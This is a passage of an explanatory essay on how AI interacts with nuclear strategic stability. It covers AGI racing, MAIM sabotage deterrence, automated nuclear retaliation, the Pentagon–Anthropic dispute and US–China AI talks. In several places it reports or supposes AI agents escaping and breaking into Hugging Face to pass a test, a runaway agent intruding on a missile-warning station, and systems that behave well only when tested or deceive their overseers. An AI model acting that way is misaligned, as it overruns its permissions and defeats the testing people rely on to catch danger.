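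The Forecasting Research Institute's own results are also hard to reconcile. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median probability of nearly 2 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, experienced forecasters gave only 1 per cent for 10 million deaths by 2045. The second threshold is far lower, so reaching it should be at least as likely over the same period, and the five extra years explain only a little of the gap. The two groups consisted of different people, but readers often treat such medians as measurements of the same thing.

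The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction, their median estimate was a few per cent if they wrote a percentage, but less than one in ten million if they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Experts may be less easily swayed, but they also have no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against.

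AI also changes faster than the forecasts. The 2022 tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared. Its superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. In a follow-up, the institute found no clear link between how well people had predicted the near future and how worried they were about catastrophe.

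Vermeer doubts that such predictions are much use for policy, so his team asked what extinction would require instead of how likely it was. That approach produces more practical advice, such as watching for the manufacture of powerful greenhouse gases. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide how to divide money between secure missile warning and testing AI systems for hidden goals, and any division implies some view of the probabilities.

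People who fear misaligned AI don't need a precise estimate, because they consider even a 1 per cent chance of extinction enough to justify a large effort. Those who fear strategic instability can start from a risk that most governments already accept is real, and argue that even a small percentage increase in it would add many expected deaths. Both arguments can hold even if the forecast is far off, but neither is a basis for ranking the two dangers when the plausible errors are larger than the difference between the estimates.

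## Whether the two dangers can be separated and where their remedies conflict

Many researchers doubt that the two risks are independent, though the last section treated them that way. They think rivalry makes dangerous machines more likely, and that dangerous machines give rivals new reasons to fight. If so, a measure against one danger might also reduce the other, or make it worse.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

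In a 2019 essay, AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe complained that people sorted the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, when there is a faulty machine or a bad person to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a technology changes everyone's situation in a way that makes harm more likely, even if nobody blunders or means any harm. For example, even if Ardia's software for tracking submarines works perfectly and Ardia has no plan to attack, Belmar may still decide to launch on warning.

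Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that structure affects how many accidents happen, so calling strategic instability a structural risk and misalignment an accident risk doesn't fully separate the two. If an engineer skips a test because a rival may deploy first, replacing the engineer won't help much, because the next one will be under the same pressure.

### Less time to find faults

Suppose a system does something dangerous in one test out of 200. If its developer runs 600 tests, there is about a 5 per cent chance that none of them reveals the problem. If fear of a rival cuts the number to 100, the chance is about 61 per cent. Even these figures overstate how well testing works, because a system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass all 600. Developers would need better methods to catch that system, and those take time to invent.

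Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this argument to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. A race also makes it harder to stop, and discovering that a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can risk delaying it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but they doubt that machine learning can speed up a treaty or a new law.

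Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

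Even with those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when you do, racing gets you 1. Holding back gets you 3 × (1 − s), where s is the chance that the rival races anyway, so holding back is better if s is below two-thirds. With the original payoffs, s would have to be below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the example shows how much depends on how rivals respond to restraint.

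They cite a 2025 study that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI, and they worry that an American race could start a Chinese one. That evidence may be out of date. Daryl Kimball's September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association describes companies and governments as already caught up in a high-stakes competition over the most advanced systems.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

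A government that expects to lose such a competition might attack its rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as one of five routes from AI to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The attacker might believe that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others, or that its rival would fail to control AGI. Ministers could therefore vote for the same strike on Belmar whether they fear its ambitions or its machines.

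The earlier formula for striking first, p > F/S, shows why this might be tempting. Suppose that bombing a data centre has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in which Ardia would lose 60, which makes F equal to 3. If Ardia would lose 30 from Belmar's success, attacking looks better once the chance of that success is above 10 per cent. In the first example of a strike on missile silos, Ardia had to be 80 per cent sure of an attack. A government that underestimated the chance of nuclear war would set the threshold for bombing a data centre even lower than 10 per cent.

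The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, when China had a few bombs, but didn't carry it out. Governments have evidently been much more cautious about preventive attacks on powerful countries than the formula implies, though none of them believed that waiting would mean permanent domination.

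### A runaway agent or an enemy attack

AI agents can also start a crisis without any government deciding to attack. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack with its own models. Suppose that, during a tense month, a company's agents in Ardia break into the ground station that receives Belmar's missile warnings. Belmar sees a skilled attack on its warning network from Ardian computers, which is roughly what it would expect before a nuclear strike. When Belmar's president calls, the Ardian president truthfully says she ordered nothing, but she can't explain what happened because the company hasn't worked it out yet.

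Belmar also has to consider that she might be lying. Once everyone knows that agents sometimes escape, a government can order a cyberattack and blame a runaway agent, which makes honest denials less believable.

The agents' only goal might be to pass a test, as it was for those that attacked Hugging Face. Proponents of both the instability view and the machine-goals view can cite this example, because the agents caused the intrusion, but it was dangerous rather than merely embarrassing because the missiles were vulnerable and there was little time to decide.

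Each danger could exist without the other. Better tracking could expose a country's missiles even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. In a world with only one government, a company could still lose control of a system it had built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that solving alignment would remove only one of the five routes to catastrophe they identify. They add that good news about machine takeover might be bad news about misuse, presumably because an obedient system is more useful to a dictator than an unreliable one.

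### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for dealing with both dangers at once is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets it out. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower can attack without being destroyed in return.

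Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position, and they want to make it safer, for example by building data centres away from cities and by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack.

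MAIM is attractive partly because states don't have to agree about what they fear. China could make the same threat against an American project whether it expected the Americans to control the result or to lose control of it. MAIM therefore relies on deterrence, which the instability view regards as fragile, to protect people from machines that pursue their own goals.

Deterrence by sabotage is weaker than nuclear deterrence because nuclear retaliation destroys cities, while successful sabotage destroys only the project. Suppose a project costs 10 and success would be worth 100. If rivals detect it 80 per cent of the time, and their sabotage then works 70 per cent of the time, the project has a 44 per cent chance of surviving. Its average net return is 44 − 10 = 34, so a government that cared only about this figure would go ahead. Rivals would have to stop the project more than 90 per cent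 of the time to deter that government. Three independent attempts would be enough, since the project would survive all three only about 9 per cent of the time (0.44³). But if each attack had a 3 per cent chance of starting a war, three attacks would bring the risk of war to about 9 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that MAIM could delay dangerous systems but probably not prevent them for ever, because AI also advances through better chips and algorithms, which may one day make huge data centres unnecessary. They add that a state might fire missiles at a building after wrongly concluding that a rival was secretly training a forbidden system there, and that the threat works only if the rival's leaders know about it and believe it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy added in 2025 that a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas a rival may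 not notice when an AI project becomes dangerous.

Later that year, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such critics that big projects are hard to hide from spies, that threats can deter even when their trigger is vague, and that the alternatives to deterrence are worse. The Cold War supports them on vagueness, since neither side knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But vagueness is more dangerous when the forbidden act is ordinary daily research, because engineers might cross the line without noticing, whereas a government would have to decide to invade Berlin.

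The conflict over security is even more awkward. People who fear misaligned AI want laboratories secure enough that thieves can't steal a model and agents can't escape, but MAIM needs laboratories that foreign saboteurs can get into. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if defences against sabotage and hacking became good enough, only the threat of missiles would be left. Better laboratory security would therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

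MAIM could also affect how AI systems behave. A state that wants to police its rivals may train AI systems to outwit and seek power over those rivals, which seems dangerous when nobody can check the systems' goals. But the delay might give researchers time to make such systems safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM would raise or lower the overall risk of nuclear war or of misalignment, and they think it deserves more study. Fujimoto and Benz call it a prominent example of arms control for military AI, which seems generous because no state has agreed to it.

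### What each view expects of the remedies

Most other proposals are less dramatic, but people who fear different things expect different results from them.

| Measure | Instability view | Machine-goals view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve any nuclear launch | Prevents automatic launches, but not haste or bad advice | Helps until a system can deceive or bypass the person | Most states want this anyway |
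| An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems | Helps stop a small clash from spreading | Gives early notice of escaped agents, if their owner notices | Cheap and probably useful |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Slow down the fighting | Keep weapons away from systems nobody can fully check | May ban some weapons that would work well |
| Testing before deployment | Finds errors and tells officers how far to trust a system | Essential, though a deceptive system might pass | The best way to avoid too much or too little trust |
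| Slower development | Helps if rivals slow down too | Gives researchers time to find and fix bad goals | Delays better missile warning |
| Faster adoption | May restore a balance, but alarms rivals | Spreads faults before anyone finds them | Good if the system works |

Testing has the widest support, but it also carries a risk, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. People disagree most about faster adoption. Michèle Flournoy wants the United States to move faster and keep very high safety standards, but people who fear that machines will pursue their own goals will doubt that anyone can do both.

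Slowing AI development is a remedy for the danger of machines pursuing their own goals, but it could worsen instability if only one country did it. If Ardia stopped for two years and Belmar didn't, Ardia's generals might fear that their missiles were no longer safe from attack and put them on higher alert. If both stopped, neither would have this reason to raise its alert level. But each would want proof that the other had stopped, and to get it, inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world.

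### Automated retaliation

The remedies conflict most sharply over whether a person must approve a nuclear launch. Requiring approval protects against a faulty machine, but a government that fears a very fast first strike may see it as a weakness, because an enemy could kill that person or cut their communications before they decided.

In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand", similar to the Soviet Perimeter system. They thought hypersonic and stealthy missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They proposed an AI-based system that would automatically carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand.

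Like Perimeter, such a system might discourage an attack on the leadership but might also turn a false alarm into a war, so even people who hold the instability view can disagree about it. Suppose Ardia's leaders face a one-in-1,000 chance of a surprise attack each year, and an automated system would halve this. The system would make nuclear war less likely only if its own chance of a mistaken launch were below one in 2,000 a year. To be 95 per cent sure of that from experience alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch.

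For people who fear machine goals, the danger depends largely on what kind of software controls the launch. A computer that follows a few fixed rules can fail badly, but engineers can read the rules. A modern AI system that weighed the evidence for itself might have learned a goal that nobody had detected. It wouldn't need to escape, deceive anyone or invent a weapon, because the government would already have given it the authority to launch.

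The United States hasn't adopted the idea. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It has other ways to survive an attack on its leaders, including submarines, airborne command posts and a line of succession. These provide much of what Lowther and McGiffin wanted without the risk of a mistaken automatic response.

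### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic had an unusual public fight in 2026 over limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that today's most advanced models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons, but that the weapons might one day be important for national defence.

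President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order against the company.

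Amodei's objection fits the instability view at least as well as the machine-goals view, because a model with no goals of its own can still be too unreliable to choose targets. The Pentagon's reply was largely about who should decide. Officials said that the law already limited what they could do, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. The point about vetoes is reasonable in a democracy, but American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy allows them after a special review. A promise to obey the law therefore leaves safety to the judgment of a department that is in a hurry. The speed of OpenAI's agreement also suggests that one company's refusal can't limit such weapons for long.

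### Talks at the United Nations

Efforts to set international limits on military AI have made little progress. The UN group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its members had asked the group to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a conference in November 2026. In early July, Secretary-General António Guterres called again for a ban on "killer robots", but Kritski and Almeida (2026) noted in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that there was still no global control on autonomous weapons. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the resolution isn't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

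Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of extreme harm will help, as they argue it did in winning support for nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Fear that rivals share may work this way, but fear that the other side will get ahead has the opposite effect, and in 2026 governments seemed to have plenty of both. The biological weapons treaty is a mixed example, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

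Fujimoto and Benz explain why inspections would be even harder for AI. Private companies lead its development, and software can be built without anything like a uranium plant that a satellite could photograph. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control, which sets limits, and that states should start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

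An agreement on autonomous incidents would be one such measure. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed it in 2021, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to harass each other's ships in dangerous ways. In the earlier example of a flash war, Belmar's guns fired on any drone that came within ten kilometres. If Belmar had told Ardia about this rule, Ardia could have programmed its drones to turn back at fifteen. Belmar would have revealed a little about its defences, but the airbase would not have been destroyed.

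The agreement is still a proposal, but the United States and China already hold talks that could include it. Naval officers from both countries met in November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Another military group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

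### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is still the clearest commitment between the two countries. It was short and not binding, and it did not cover warning systems or the software used to advise leaders.

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in the United States that month, and that the governments set the next for 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the November round took place. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and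 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel still seems to be little more than a plan. Ten days before the planned meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Without such a rule, the Ardian president in the earlier example could have a working line to the other government but no useful information to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic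 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold might exclude an intrusion into a missile-warning station, which could be very dangerous before it damaged anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent described a wider agreement about military AI, but his wording varied. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. An automatic gun that defends a warship would break the first rule but probably be allowed under the other two. The same is true of a swarm of drones that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack.

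The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also said he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

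On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. At the end of 2026, economic officials lead the talks on AI, naval officers discuss encounters at sea, and the three presidents have promised nuclear talks. If AI agents broke into a missile-warning station during a naval clash, the incident would concern all three groups, and nobody has said which of them should respond.
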